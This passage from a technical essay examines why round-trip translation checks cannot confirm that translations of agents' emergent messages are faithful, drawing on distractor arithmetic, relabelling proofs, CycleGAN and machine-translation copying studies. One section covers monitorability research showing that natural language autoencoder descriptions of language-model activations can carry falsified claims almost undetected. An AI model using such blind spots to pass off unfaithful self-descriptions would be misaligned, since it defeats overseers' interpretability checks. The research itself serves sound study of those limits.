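and solving for r gives the formula above. But in the harder task of *Hidden Messages*, wrong messages did not lead to guessing. If every damaged message sends the listener to a wrong image, the accuracy afterwards is only rA, and 60% would mean that about 77% of the messages survived. The same score can come from a translator that erases 27% of the messages or from one that falsifies 23% of them. The success rate doesn't separate the two, so one has to look at which images the listener picks when it fails.

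Nor is it 73% of the information, since the listener may not need everything that a message says.

Sampling error also matters. With 1,000 rounds, the 60% has a margin of about three points either way, which puts the retained share between 69% and 78% even if the 78.4% is treated as exact. The 78.4% is itself an average over five training runs, with a standard error of 2.6 points. A real test should use the accuracy of the particular pair under study, measured on the same rounds that the test replays. A convenient way to estimate the margin is to draw many random samples from the list of rounds, keeping each round's two choices together, and recompute the share each time.

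### Easy distractors make the test easy to pass

As the translator that kept only the colour showed, easy distractors can hide lost detail. With 80 categories of photograph, one can work out how much. Suppose that F keeps only the category, so every photograph of a giraffe becomes "a giraffe". G turns that into a message which tells the listener "giraffe" and nothing else, and the listener guesses among any candidates that fit. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the agents be perfect with their original messages and let all 80 categories be equally common. If each of the nine distractors has a probability p of sharing the target's category, the listener succeeds with probability

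[1 − (1 − p)¹⁰] / (10p).

| Where the nine distractors come from | p | Success after the round trip | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 categories | 1/80 | 94.6% | 94% |
| Ten categories in one supercategory | 1/10 | 65.1% | 61% |
| The target's own category | 1 | 10% | 0% |

With random distractors the translator looks nearly perfect, although it has thrown away everything about the photographs except one noun.

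A related kind of round trip provides some recent evidence of how large this effect can be in practice. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a pair of models that work with a language model's internal state, a list of numbers called an activation. One model describes the activation in English, and the other rebuilds the numbers from the description. Denamganaï used the second model to judge between two descriptions by selecting the one whose rebuilt numbers were closer to the original.

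When the competing description belonged to a different conversation, the judge preferred the right one in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then made the test harder by pairing the right description with a copy in which one claim was changed, for example from trademark law to copyright. The judge preferred the original only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This result comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval is 47% to 73%, so it is consistent with guessing.

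This happened because swapping in another conversation's description increased the error in the rebuilt numbers by almost 24 degrees (the paper measures error as an angle), whereas falsifying one claim increased it by 0.06 degrees. The study covers one pair of models and assumes that the first model's own description is true, which nobody can verify directly. The candidates were also texts, not pictures. Still, the same English looked perfect or almost worthless depending on which alternatives it was compared with, and there is no obvious reason why agents' messages would be different.

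Changing the number of candidates also changes the score. The agents in the category game were right 93.6% of the time with two images and 70.5% with ten. Denamganaï corrects for this by counting the share of distractors that the true candidate outscores, which has a chance level of 50% for a line-up of any length. A round-trip check that uses this measure needs the listener's score for every candidate, not only its final pick. The measure makes line-ups of different lengths comparable, but it doesn't correct for distractors that are too easy.

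Distractors can be too hard for the listener, because an agent that trained with random distractors may never have learned to tell one giraffe from another. Suppose its accuracy on a line-up of giraffes is 20% with the original messages and 15% after the round trip. The formula gives a retained share of 50%, but with 1,000 rounds, sampling error in the 15% alone means the share could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. It is better to test several levels of difficulty, report the listener's accuracy with the original messages at each, and draw conclusions from the hardest level at which that accuracy is still high.

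### Listeners that respond to features without names

Hard distractors show whether F lost detail, but not whether English has words for that detail. The agents only have to win the game, and they can do so in ways no person would think of.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved a version of this. They call a protocol semantically consistent if two images that receive the same message are, on average, more alike than two images picked at random. In symbols, with X for the image and Var for how widely images are spread out,

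average over messages m of Var(X | m) < Var(X).

This is a weak requirement, and any human language meets it, because photographs that people call "giraffe" look more alike than photographs in general. Yet in a game where the listener picks from several candidates, a protocol can be optimal without meeting it.

The case of two candidates shows why. A listener that knows the protocol perfectly is only in trouble if the target and the distractor happen to have the same message. If P(m) is the share of images that receive message m, this happens with probability

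Σ P(m)².

The best sender minimizes this sum by using all its messages equally often. The formula doesn't depend on which images share a message. The sender could sort the photographs into equal piles by the brightness of a few pixels. If the listener knew the rule, the pair would do as well as a pair that sorted the photographs by what they show. With ten candidates, 80 such piles would give the same 94.6% as the 80 categories in the table above.

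The proof assumes that the listener has unlimited abilities and that the distractors are drawn from the same pool as the target, independently of it. Real networks find some rules much easier to learn than others, so Ben Zion and colleagues also trained agents on simple drawings of coloured shapes. They measured the spread of the images that shared a message and compared it with the spread when the same messages were assigned to images at random. The spread was about 18% lower than with random assignment for agents that had to pick the target from 41 candidates, and about 48% lower for agents that had to reconstruct the image from the message. Messages from the picking game therefore grouped similar images to some extent, but much less than messages from the reconstruction game. The picking agents were still far better at picking, with 62% accuracy against 32% for the reconstruction agents.

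*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) trained agents on pairs of photographs showing different kinds of object, then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents that had trained with both seeing the same photographs still identified the right noise pattern 95% of the time, and those that had trained with different photographs of the same kinds of object did so 87% of the time, where chance was 50%. The noise showed no objects, so the symbols in those rounds did not convey object names.

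Bouchacourt and Baroni also looked at which images the agents' networks treated as similar. The sender's and listener's similarities matched each other almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98) but only weakly matched those of the image features they had received as input (0.33). Two photographs of avocados that were close together in the input ended up far apart in the agents' networks, while a cabin in a field and a telephone became almost identical.

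Part of this result does not carry over to Levy and colleagues' agents. Bouchacourt and Baroni's sender saw both images, and when they swapped which of two noise patterns was the target, its preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The symbol seems to have meant something like "the one with more of this". Levy and colleagues' sender sees only the target, so it can't compare it with the distractors. Their messages also correspond partly to object types. In a separate test on photographs with a single labelled object, 67% of the messages had more than half of their images in one supercategory, and 23% had more than 90% in one. Many messages therefore group photographs in some other way.

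If the agents in the giraffe game do rely on backgrounds, as Levy and colleagues suspect, the listener will do badly on messages translated back from ordinary captions, and a better captioning model would not help. Before blaming the translator for a low score, a researcher can repeat Bouchacourt and Baroni's test by feeding her own agents noise. If they still communicate well, naming the objects in the photographs cannot be a full translation of their messages.

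## Why a perfect round trip can hide a false translation

Suppose that every message in a protocol comes back unchanged. It is natural to conclude that the English in the middle was right. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. F turned the message into an English text, and G turned that text back into the same message.
2. G saw only the text, so the text contained enough to pick out the message.
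3. G picked out the message by taking the English words in their ordinary sense.
4. So a person who takes the words in their ordinary sense learns from the text what the listener learns from the message.

The researcher observes step 1, and step 2 follows if she kept the original message away from G. Step 3 is an assumption about how G works that the test doesn't check. G may have learned to return AX for "blue circle" only because F always writes "blue circle" for AX. F may also have copied the letters AX into its English, as translation systems sometimes do with words they can't handle. In either case the text is a private code from which G can recover the message, but its ordinary English meaning is wrong or irrelevant.

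Step 4 also has a smaller gap, because even a G that interprets English perfectly can drop part of a text. Suppose F translates AX as "large red circle". The protocol can't express size, so a correct G drops "large" and returns AX. The round trip recovers the original message even though F added a size that wasn't in it.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, frame the problem as the difference between identifying a thing and describing it. Natural language autoencoders are the paired models in Denamganaï's study that turn an activation into English and back. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In Šekrst and Geld's example, one part of the description is that the activation responds to words like "sorry", and the other is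 that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about "sorry" may be enough to identify the right activation. If so, replacing the part about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

That example is invented, but Denamganaï measured something similar by rebuilding activations from descriptions and checking which of 40 real activations each one matched best. The original descriptions led to the right activation 95.0% of the time, compared with 94.9% for descriptions with one falsified claim.

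People make this faulty inference today. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that they treat the quality of the rebuilt activation as the test of whether a description is faithful, although nothing in the training objective forces the description to be faithful.

### Relabelling the English changes nothing

One can prove that a round trip never distinguishes a faithful translator from a scrambled one with a matching G. Let s be a rule that replaces every English text with some English text, such that no two texts get the same replacement and every text gets used. Let s⁻¹ be the rule that undoes it. Now build a new pair of translators:

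F′(m) = s(F(m)) and G′(e) = G(s⁻¹(e)).

F′ translates as F does and then swaps the text for its replacement. G′ first restores the original text and then translates as G does. The message round trip through the new pair is

G′(F′(m)) = G(s⁻¹(s(F(m)))) = G(F(m)).

The replacement and its reversal cancel, so every round trip gives the same result as before. This holds for any s and any pair of translators. If the original pair returned 73% of the messages correctly, the new pair returns the same 73% correctly and makes the same mistakes on the rest.

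In the toy protocol, AX means a red circle, AY a red square, BX a blue circle and BY a blue square. If F gives each message a different one of these four descriptions, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible assignments. For each assignment, a G that reverses it recovers every message, so all 24 pairs score 100%.

| True descriptions, out of four | Number of assignments |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
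| 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 9 |

No assignment can get exactly three descriptions right, because the fourth would then have to be right too. Of the 24 possible assignments, only one is faithful, and nine describe every message falsely. One of those nine gets every word wrong by translating AX as "blue square", AY as "blue circle", BX as "red square" and BY as "red circle". Averaged over all 24 assignments, one description in four is true, the same rate expected from assigning the descriptions at random.

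Starting from English doesn't expose the false translation either. The English round trip through the new pair is s(F(G(s⁻¹(e)))). If the original F and G returned every text intact, this reduces to s(s⁻¹(e)), which is e. For example, the all-wrong assignment translates "red circle" to BY, then BY back to "red circle".

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved the corresponding result for images. CycleGAN is a method for converting pictures from one kind to another, such as between two kinds of medical scan, without matched examples. Its training score rewards pictures that survive a trip there and back, and output that resembles real pictures of the target kind in the right proportions. Moriakov and colleagues showed that any perfect solution stays perfect after a relabelling that preserves those proportions and, conversely, that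 any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such relabelling. Swapping just two equally common items is therefore enough to produce a second perfect solution.

### The listener gets the same message either way

Using the agents' own listener as the judge doesn't solve the problem. The sender sees a red circle and sends AX. The all-wrong F writes "blue square", its partner G turns that back into AX, and the listener picks the red circle. The listener never sees the English. It receives the same message a faithful pair would have delivered, so it makes the same choice with the same confidence. All 24 pairs therefore get the same choice score and the same belief score, however many rounds the researcher plays and however hard she makes the distractors.

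Several of the controls described earlier also give the same result for the faithful pair and the all-wrong pair. If she assigns the texts to the wrong rounds, the score drops equally for both. If she sends the message for one of the distractors through F and G, the listener picks that distractor in both cases. These controls can show that the English carried the message to G, but that is also true of the all-wrong pair.

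A person who reads "blue square" and looks for the object will pick the wrong one.

### What a pass does establish

A successful round trip does prove that the English carries information about the original message. Let M be the original message, E the English text and M′ the message that comes back. The mutual information I(M; E) measures how many bits of uncertainty about M a reader loses by knowing E and how E depends on M. With four equally common messages, the reader starts with two bits of uncertainty. A text that identifies the message removes both bits, and a text that gives only the colour removes one.

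If G sees nothing but the English, then

I(M; E) ≥ I(M; M′).

This is the data-processing inequality. We can prove it by calculating how much E and M′ together reveal about M in two ways. The first starts with what E reveals and adds whatever M′ reveals beyond that. G made M′ from E alone, so M′ adds nothing and the total is I(M; E). The second starts with what M′ reveals, I(M; M′), and adds whatever E reveals beyond that. This addition can't be negative, so I(M; E) is at least I(M; M′). The inequality holds even if G guesses at random, as long as its guesses don't depend on the original message except through E.

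A perfect score on the toy protocol therefore proves that the English carries two bits about the message, which is everything there is to know about it. This is true for all 24 assignments, including the nine that are entirely false. G can recover the message because it has the right codebook. A person with the same codebook could also recover every message, but an ordinary reader has only ordinary English. The inequality holds whatever codebook G learned before the test. Denamganaï likewise warns that his own measurements bound how much information the text contains, and that a particular reader may extract a different amount.

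The inequality works in one direction only. If a faulty G returns AX for every input, M′ carries no information about M, although F's English may be perfect. A low score can also occur when no information is lost. Suppose F is faithful but G swaps circles and squares every time. No message comes back intact, so exact recovery is 0%, yet M′ still uniquely identifies M. A researcher could discover this by tabulating which message came back for each message sent and finding a one-to-one pattern.

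If G gives probabilities rather than a single answer, she can use a finer version of the bound. Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Principled Paraphrase Generation with Parallel Corpora*, rely on it to train a paraphrasing system. In the notation used here,

I(M; E) ≥ H(M) + average of log₂ q(M | E),

where H(M) is the uncertainty at the start and q(M | E) is the probability that G gives to the true message. If G always gives the true message a probability of 90%, the English carries at least 2 + log₂ 0.9 ≈ 1.85 bits.

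### False passes and false alarms

The table follows AX through translators that are either correct or swap circles and squares.

| F writes | G | Message returned | Verdict on F |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red circle" (correct) | correct | AX | deserved pass |
| "red circle" (correct) | swaps the shapes | AY | false alarm |
| "red square" (wrong) | correct | AY | deserved failure |
| "red square" (wrong) | swaps the shapes | AX | false pass |

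Two faulty translators produce a false pass only if their errors cancel. If F swaps the shapes and G swaps the colours, AX comes back as BY. How likely the errors are to cancel depends on where G came from.

Suppose the researcher initially gives each translator a 50% chance of being right and assumes that a wrong one is equally likely to use any of the 23 false assignments. If F and G go wrong independently, their errors rarely match, so a perfect score raises the probability that F is faithful to 23/24, or about 96%. If G learned to reverse whatever F writes, a perfect score was certain, so the probability stays at 50%. Real translators usually fall between these two cases. Even two that never trained together can share a mistake if both learned from the same misleading captions.

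Both kinds of error occur in systems that translate English into formal logic, where a computer can check the result independently. In *VeriTrans*, Liu and Srivastva (2026) translated 2,100 English specifications into logical formulas and back, and scored the returned English by its word overlap with the original. Of the 800 cases that scored 90 or more, 98.3% had a formula logically equivalent to the reference, so about 14 were wrong. Of the 552 cases that scored below 70, 54.1% were also equivalent, so rejecting everything below 70 would have discarded about 300 correct translations.

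High scores were informative in that system, but the rates depend on how often its translators were right overall, so there is no reason to expect the same rates on agents' messages. Liu and Srivastva write that the procedure does not test whether the English and the formula mean the same thing, and that its behaviour is specific to the system.

A capable back-translator can make a false translation pass by repairing its errors, which was Brislin's worry about questionnaires. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, show this with a sentence about inserting an element into a list. A language model wrote several formal versions of the sentence and described each one in English. A language model then compared the descriptions with the original. One version could crash if the element was null (an empty value), and another had an extra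 parenthesis that made it unusable. Both got a perfect score of 1.000, the same as the correct version. A compile check caught the extra parenthesis, and automatically generated tests caught the version that could crash.

### Two sentences that share a translation

An English round trip can also change a sentence's meaning even when each translation, taken alone, is acceptable. Ormazabal and colleagues studied programs that paraphrase a sentence by translating it into another language and back. Their example is the Spanish sentence "Irá a la escuela", which leaves out the pronoun and can mean either "He will go to school" or "She will go to school". A program can therefore start with "he" and return "she".

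They worked out how likely this is. If x is the original sentence, x′ the returned one and y a translation between them, then

P(x′ | x) = P(x′) × Σ P(y | x) P(y | x′) / P(y),

where the sum runs over all possible translations y. The sum is large when x and x′ share a probable translation, even if they mean different things.

Suppose the two English sentences are equally common, and each becomes "Irá a la escuela" half the time and a Spanish sentence with the right pronoun the other half. The ambiguous sentence then has probability 1/2. The sum is (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/2, and multiplying by P(x′) = 1/2 gives 1/4, so "he" comes back as "she" a quarter of the time.

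Ormazabal and colleagues propose counting two sentences as paraphrases only if they have the same possible translations with the same probabilities. This rule separates "he" from "she" because Spanish translations can include the pronoun. It wouldn't separate "large blue square" from "small blue square" in the toy protocol, since BY is the only message available for both.

Such ambiguity can also raise the score. Suppose 90% of the blue squares in the test phrases are large, and F has learned from similar phrases to translate BY as "large blue square" every time. Nine out of ten of these phrases then come back word for word. F is only filling in the most common size, but the matches make it look as if the protocol expresses size. In the tenth phrase, "small" comes back as "large", even though G produced the only suitable message.

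### Do fluency and structure rule out the false translations?

The best reply to the relabelling proof is that real translators aren't chosen at random from all possible relabellings. F writes fluent English, and as a neural network it tends to treat similar messages similarly and would have difficulty learning an arbitrary table of thousands of entries. Requiring translators to be fluent, simple and regular rules out most of the scrambled ones.

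Consider a larger protocol with ten symbols for colours and ten for shapes, which makes 100 messages. There are 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, ways to assign 100 descriptions to them. If each symbol must always translate to the same word, only 2 × 10! × 10! assignments remain, or about 26 trillion (the 2 is there because an outsider doesn't know which position in the message stands for colour). The requirement rules out almost all the assignments, but only one of the 26 trillion that remain is faithful.

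In the small protocol, the same requirement cuts the 24 assignments to eight. One is faithful, two get half the descriptions right, and five get every description wrong. The share that is completely false rises from 9 in 24 to 5 in 8, because partly right assignments are often irregular and so are excluded.

The simplest survivor just swaps "red" and "blue".

| Message | What the sender means | F′ writes | G′ returns |
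|---|---|---|---|
| AX | red circle | "blue circle" | AX |
| AY | red square | "blue square" | AY |
| BX | blue circle | "red circle" | BX |
| BY | blue square | "red square" | BY |

The English is as fluent as before. The rule "A is blue, B is red" is as short as the true rule, and each letter still has its own word, so the translation is fully compositional. The pattern also extends to new messages, so if the agents add a letter Z for triangles, F′ translates AZ as "blue triangle". Rewording the English wouldn't reveal the swap either, because a G′ that handles paraphrases also maps "a circle that is blue" to AX.

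The round-trip score is 100%, and the listener always picks the right object. But a person who uses this English translation to choose between a red circle and a blue circle will be wrong every time, while guessing would be right half the time.

Neural networks do learn swaps of this kind. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate pictures, using the same collection of handwritten digits as both source and target. Although the obvious solution was to leave every picture unchanged, the network tended to exchange whole classes of digits, for instance turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. Moriakov and colleagues suggest that a network which represents the digit separately from the handwriting style can learn any reordering of the ten digits. If they are right, a bias toward regular structure makes systematic swaps easier to learn. They also suspect that whether this happens depends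 heavily on the network's design, so the result doesn't show how often a translator of agents' messages would make such swaps.

The reply is stronger when the subject matter is asymmetrical. Coloured shapes are symmetrical, in that nothing about circles makes red more likely than blue. But if the messages describe photographs, a translator that swapped "red" and "blue" would keep writing about blue tomatoes and red skies, and a model of ordinary English would mark those sentences as odd. If red things were twice as common as blue ones in the photographs, the frequencies of the two words would also reveal the swap. Some swaps would still be hard to detect in photographs. For example, an F that exchanged "left" and "right" would write normal-sounding sentences, because mirror images are usually just as plausible as the originals. Moriakov and colleagues looked for this symmetry in brain scans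 by flipping CycleGAN's output horizontally. The basic training score was noticeably symmetrical under the flip, but the measured accuracy of the pictures clearly was not.

According to Šekrst and Geld, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models in their natural language autoencoders on summaries written by the language model Claude, then penalised the describing model for drifting from that style. Without these measures, nothing would have required its text to be readable. The measures seem to have worked on the wording. When Denamganaï had an outside model reword the descriptions in one such pair, the typical rewording shifted the rebuilt activation by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. He had predicted a large shift, on the theory that models trained together develop private conventions.

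There is also some evidence that true statements help the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, although the results were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims close to the topic also mattered more than unrelated ones. Both results would be expected if the second model relied on closeness to the topic, because true claims are often close to it. Anyone can check claims about the input against the text, but readers have to rely on the description for claims about what the model was doing with the input, which the tests did not cover.

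## Copied words and inflated scores in machine translation

Human languages, unlike emergent protocols, have trusted reference translations, so machine translation researchers have used them to check whether a good round trip goes with a good translation. The best-known comparisons tested free translation websites from 2005 and statistical systems from before neural networks replaced them, so they are poor evidence about current translators. But they show how a round-trip score can rise because a system translated less.

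### Twenty round trips from 2005

Somers took four texts of about 100 sentences each. Two were French web pages from the tourist offices of Marseilles and the ski resort of Barèges, and two came from the proceedings of the European Parliament. He ran each text through five free websites (Babelfish, Freetranslation, Systran, ProMT and Worldlingo) and had each site translate its own output back. This gave him 20 forward translations to compare with human translations, and 20 round trips to compare with the originals.

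He used two automatic scores. One was BLEU, the word-overlap score that Levy and colleagues also used. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of single words and of two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where B is a penalty for output that is shorter than the reference. Without the penalty, a system could score well by writing only the words it was sure of. Somers gives BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. His other measure, the F-score, combines the share of the output that matches the reference with the share of the reference that the output covers.

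If the round trip reliably predicted forward quality, the correlation between forward and round-trip scores would be close to 1. Somers found a correlation of −0.04 for BLEU and 0.61 for the F-score, and he considered even 0.61 far too weak to be useful. For two of the four texts, the website with the best forward score came fourth or fifth out of five on the round trip. The round-trip score was often higher than the forward score, especially when the forward score was low. Part of that gap is harmless, because a correct forward translation can differ from the single human reference, while a round trip is scored against the text it started from.

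Somers also tested whether a round trip can show which texts are easy to translate. He used Freetranslation on three texts from the first experiment and three easier ones: *Goldilocks and the Three Bears*, Canadian weather forecasts and a tourist's phrase book. The forward BLEU scores were somewhat higher for the easy texts, but the round-trip scores made all six look about equally hard. The correlation between forward and round-trip scores was −0.31 for BLEU and 0.59 for the F-score.

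Six texts are too few to support much of a conclusion, since the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.31 runs from about −0.90 to 0.67. For the first experiment, treating the 20 translations as independent gives an interval from −0.47 to 0.41, which rules out a strong relationship between the two BLEU scores.

### "Tit for tat" and "home page"

Somers gives an example of a false pass from Babelfish, which translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as the meaningless "melharuco para o tat". It replaced "tit" with the name of a bird and left "tat" as it was. Translating the phrase back into English reversed each step and produced "tit for tat" again, so a useless translation got a perfect score.

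In the false alarm, the original English sentence asked the reader to select a link to look at "our home page". The Italian translation was quite acceptable, apart from a possible mistake in grammatical gender, but the English that came back began "Selections this connection in order to watch". The Italian word "selezioni" can mean either "select" or "selections", and the return translation used the wrong one.

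Somers thinks the first kind of error explains many of the high round-trip scores. When these systems failed to analyse a sentence, they translated it word for word. Translating the result back the same way recovers much the same words, even if the intermediate translation makes no sense. One sentence about a court case came back with the phrase "the courts it released have has cleans made", yet Somers reports a BLEU score of 0.5882 for the whole sentence.

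That is close to the share of words in the returned sentence that match the original (19 out of 32). The formula above gives only about 0.16, because just one four-word sequence survived. Somers used a particular implementation of BLEU in his experiments, and he notes that different implementations gave significantly different results. His seems to have weighted single words heavily.

Both scores are higher for output that uses the right words, whether or not it is grammatical or makes sense. He therefore concluded only that round trips fail to identify good translations when quality is measured with automatic scores. He wanted to repeat the experiments with people rating how intelligible the translations were.

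Aiken and Park (2010), in *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, used Google Translate to turn ten English passages into Korean and back, and an English speaker rated how well they could understand each result. The same person also rated Google's English translations of Korean versions written by a fluent speaker. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.65, but BLEU scores did not correlate significantly with either.

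Aiken and Park's study doesn't show whether a good round trip goes with a good forward translation, because nobody rated the Korean that Google had written. They concluded that the round trip was a good predictor of one-way accuracy, but their one-way translations went from Korean to English, which is the return half of the round trip. The study's BLEU scores are also strange, because an exact copy of a passage scored only 0.69 on average when it should score 1.

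### Why copying moves the two scores in opposite directions

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, blame the old negative results on copying. One of their examples is an English sentence that contains the words "reclassified" and "Biotech". A statistical system that knows neither word translates the sentence into German and back as follows:

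1. It writes "reclassified" unchanged in the middle of the German sentence.
2. The human reference has a German word there, so the copied word doesn't match. Every longer sequence that contains the copied word also fails to match, and the forward score falls.
3. On the way back, the German-to-English system doesn't recognise "reclassified" as a German word, so it copies it again.
4. The original English sentence contains "reclassified", so the word now matches, and the round-trip score rises.

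A system that translates the word has to translate it correctly in both directions, and even then the result may not match the original. In the same example, a neural system correctly translated "Biotech" as "Biotechnologie", which came back as "Biotechnology". The meaning was the same, but the word didn't match. The neural system therefore had the better forward score and the worse round-trip score.

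A little algebra shows how strong this effect can be. Let u be the share of words that a system doesn't know. Let a be the chance that a word it translates matches the human reference, and k the chance that such a word comes back unchanged. To keep things simple, count only single words and assume that a copied word never matches the reference. If the system copies its unknown words, then

forward score = a(1 − u),

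round-trip score = k(1 − u) + u = k + (1 − k)u.

As u grows, the first score falls and the second rises. If the system drops its unknown words instead, the remaining words match as often as before, but the output is too short, so the same length penalty, B = exp(1 − 1/(1 − u)), multiplies both scores. The table uses a = 0.6 and k = 0.8, with scores out of 100.

| Unknown words | Forward, copying | Round trip, copying | Forward, dropping | Round trip, dropping |
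|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 10% | 54 | 82 | 54 | 72 |
| 20% | 48 | 84 | 47 | 62 |

When systems differ only in how many words they know, the correlation between the two scores is exactly −1 if they copy unknown words and exactly +1 if they drop them.

### Copying switched on and off

Zhuo and colleagues ran this comparison with Moses, a toolkit for phrase-based translation. A phrase-based system learns a table of short phrases and their likely translations, then assembles its output from the table. The researchers trained their systems on news commentary and tested them in six directions, to and from English for each of German, Czech and French. The systems copied unknown words in one condition and dropped them in the other.

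The table gives two kinds of correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU. Pearson's measures how close the scores lie to a straight line. Kendall's uses only the rankings. It is the share of system pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders.

| Direction | Pearson, copying | Pearson, dropping | Kendall, copying | Kendall, dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
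| German to English | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| English to German | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Czech to English | −0.99 | 0.99 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| English to Czech | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| French to English | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| English to French | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 1.00 |

The Pearson figures look almost too good, and the Kendall figures are much weaker. One reason is that each correlation is calculated from very few systems. The paper's main text mentions six, but the appendix describes five, and the Kendall figures are more consistent with five. Five systems make ten pairs, so a value of −0.40 means that three pairs agree and seven disagree. Six systems make 15 pairs, and no split of those pairs gives −0.40 unless some scores tie. With five systems, two unrelated rankings would produce a Kendall value of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time.

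In the French-to-English row, the Pearson value with copying is −1.00, but the Kendall value is positive. A single outlying system can cause this. Suppose four systems have forward scores of 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 and round-trip scores of 50.0, 50.1, 50.2 and 50.3, while a fifth scores 10 forward and 70 on the round trip. Six of the ten pairs of systems are in the same order on both scores, so Kendall's value is 0.20. Pearson's is −1.00 because the fifth system is so far from the others that it almost entirely determines the line. These invented numbers reproduce both published figures, so a Pearson value near −1 doesn't show that the round trip ranked most of the systems backwards.

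The five systems also differed only in the probability threshold, from 0.00005 to 0.5, below which Zhuo and colleagues discarded phrases. A higher threshold leaves a smaller phrase table and therefore more unknown words. Unknown words are the quantity u in the algebra above, and varying u alone should produce correlations near −1 and +1. The experiment is good evidence that copying can reverse the relationship between the two scores, but weaker evidence about how well round trips rank systems that differ in many ways, as Somers's five websites did.

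It also doesn't prove that copying caused Somers's results. He found a BLEU correlation near zero, not near −1, and a positive one for the F-score. He attributed his results to word-for-word translation, which includes copying words ("tat") but also replacing them in ways that can be reversed ("tit" with the name of a bird). Still, under both explanations, the system makes changes it can easily undo.

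### How much copying is too much

Zhuo and colleagues measured how often systems copy by counting the output words that exactly matched a word in the source sentence. In a statistical system's output, 17.4% of words matched when it translated from German to English and 21.5% from English to German. For mBART50, a neural system that covers 50 languages, the figures were 9.3% and 9.5%.

Some of this copying is correct, since words like "Berlin" are the same in English and German. According to Zhuo and colleagues, most of the neural system's copies were proper nouns, while the statistical system also copied many ordinary words. If about 9% of words should stay the same in either system, the statistical system wrongly copied roughly 8% to 12% of its words.

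That estimate is probably high for statistical systems in general, because the one they measured had a threshold of 0.4, near the top of their range, and so contained relatively few phrases. Their abstract says neural translation lacks the copy mechanism. It does lack the rule that passes unknown words through, but a neural network can still learn to copy. They then used round-trip scores to predict the forward scores of neural systems, and had other systems do the return translation to expose copying.

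### Neural networks that learned to copy

Levy and colleagues' translator is an "unsupervised" neural system, meaning that it learned without paired texts. Copying can be much more common in such systems. Liu, Chronopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Copying Problem of Unsupervised NMT*, trained several of them on photograph captions in English, German and French. Copied tokens (words or pieces of words) made up between 83% and 89% of the output, and BLEU was at most 0.22 out of 100. One system produced an English description of a man in an orange hat when asked for German.

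During training, the English–French system's round-trip error fell quickly as the share of copied tokens rose, so this failure looked like progress. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty for starting a translation in the wrong language, copying fell to between 5% and 12%, and BLEU rose to between 28 and 43. The systems could learn to translate these captions, but copying had been an easier way to recover the original sentence.

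With much more training text, from news articles, copying depended heavily on the languages. These are averages over both directions, without the added penalty.

| English paired with | Copied tokens |
|---|---|
| Russian | 11% |
| German | 18% |
| French | 23% |
| Chinese | 29% |
| Kazakh | 57% |
| Gujarati | 68% |

The penalty reduced copying to 42% for Kazakh and 52% for Gujarati, but the translations remained very poor. The ordinary system returned a Kazakh sentence meaning "Actually, I have no objection" without translating it. The system with the penalty produced an English but incorrect translation, a garbled word followed by "I have no idea".

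Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) explain in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* that the round-trip error does not restrict the text in the middle. Any rule that gives each sentence its own distinct replacement would let the original be recovered, as the relabelling proof also showed. Copying is especially easy when a single model handles both directions and picks its output from one vocabulary shared by both languages. It also keeps all the information in the original sentence, some of which translation can lose.

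Kim and colleagues tested this on two tiny artificial languages whose words were single letters, lower-case in one language and upper-case in the other. A network was supposed to turn "a" into "A" and back, but leaving the letter unchanged would also produce a perfect round trip. They trained ten networks that began with the same internal representation for both cases of each letter, and all ten learned to change the case. Of ten networks that began with separate representations, only two did. All 20 reached zero error on the round trip, including the eight that did not learn the intended translation.

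### From unknown words to agents' symbols

All of this copying took place between human languages or, in the last experiment, between upper and lower case. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of copying in a translator of agents' messages, so what follows is an argument by analogy.

In a message round trip, F might copy the agents' symbols into its English. If F wrote "a man on a court 35 40", G could recover the message from the last two symbols and ignore the rest. Testing the listener's choice wouldn't expose this fault, just as it wouldn't expose any other private code. In an English round trip, G might copy English words into its message. The listener has never received such words, so a check for legal messages would catch them before they reached it.

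Copying could also affect Levy and colleagues' system, which puts agents' symbols and English words in a shared internal space and trains partly by back-translation, like the systems that copied captions. Chronopoulou and Fraser, who helped build the system that Levy and colleagues adapted, were among the four researchers who studied copying in 2023. According to their study, sharing one space lets a model produce a word from the wrong language at any point in a sentence. An agent's symbol also has no natural connection to any English word, so this case is more like the separate letters in Kim and colleagues' experiment than the matched ones.

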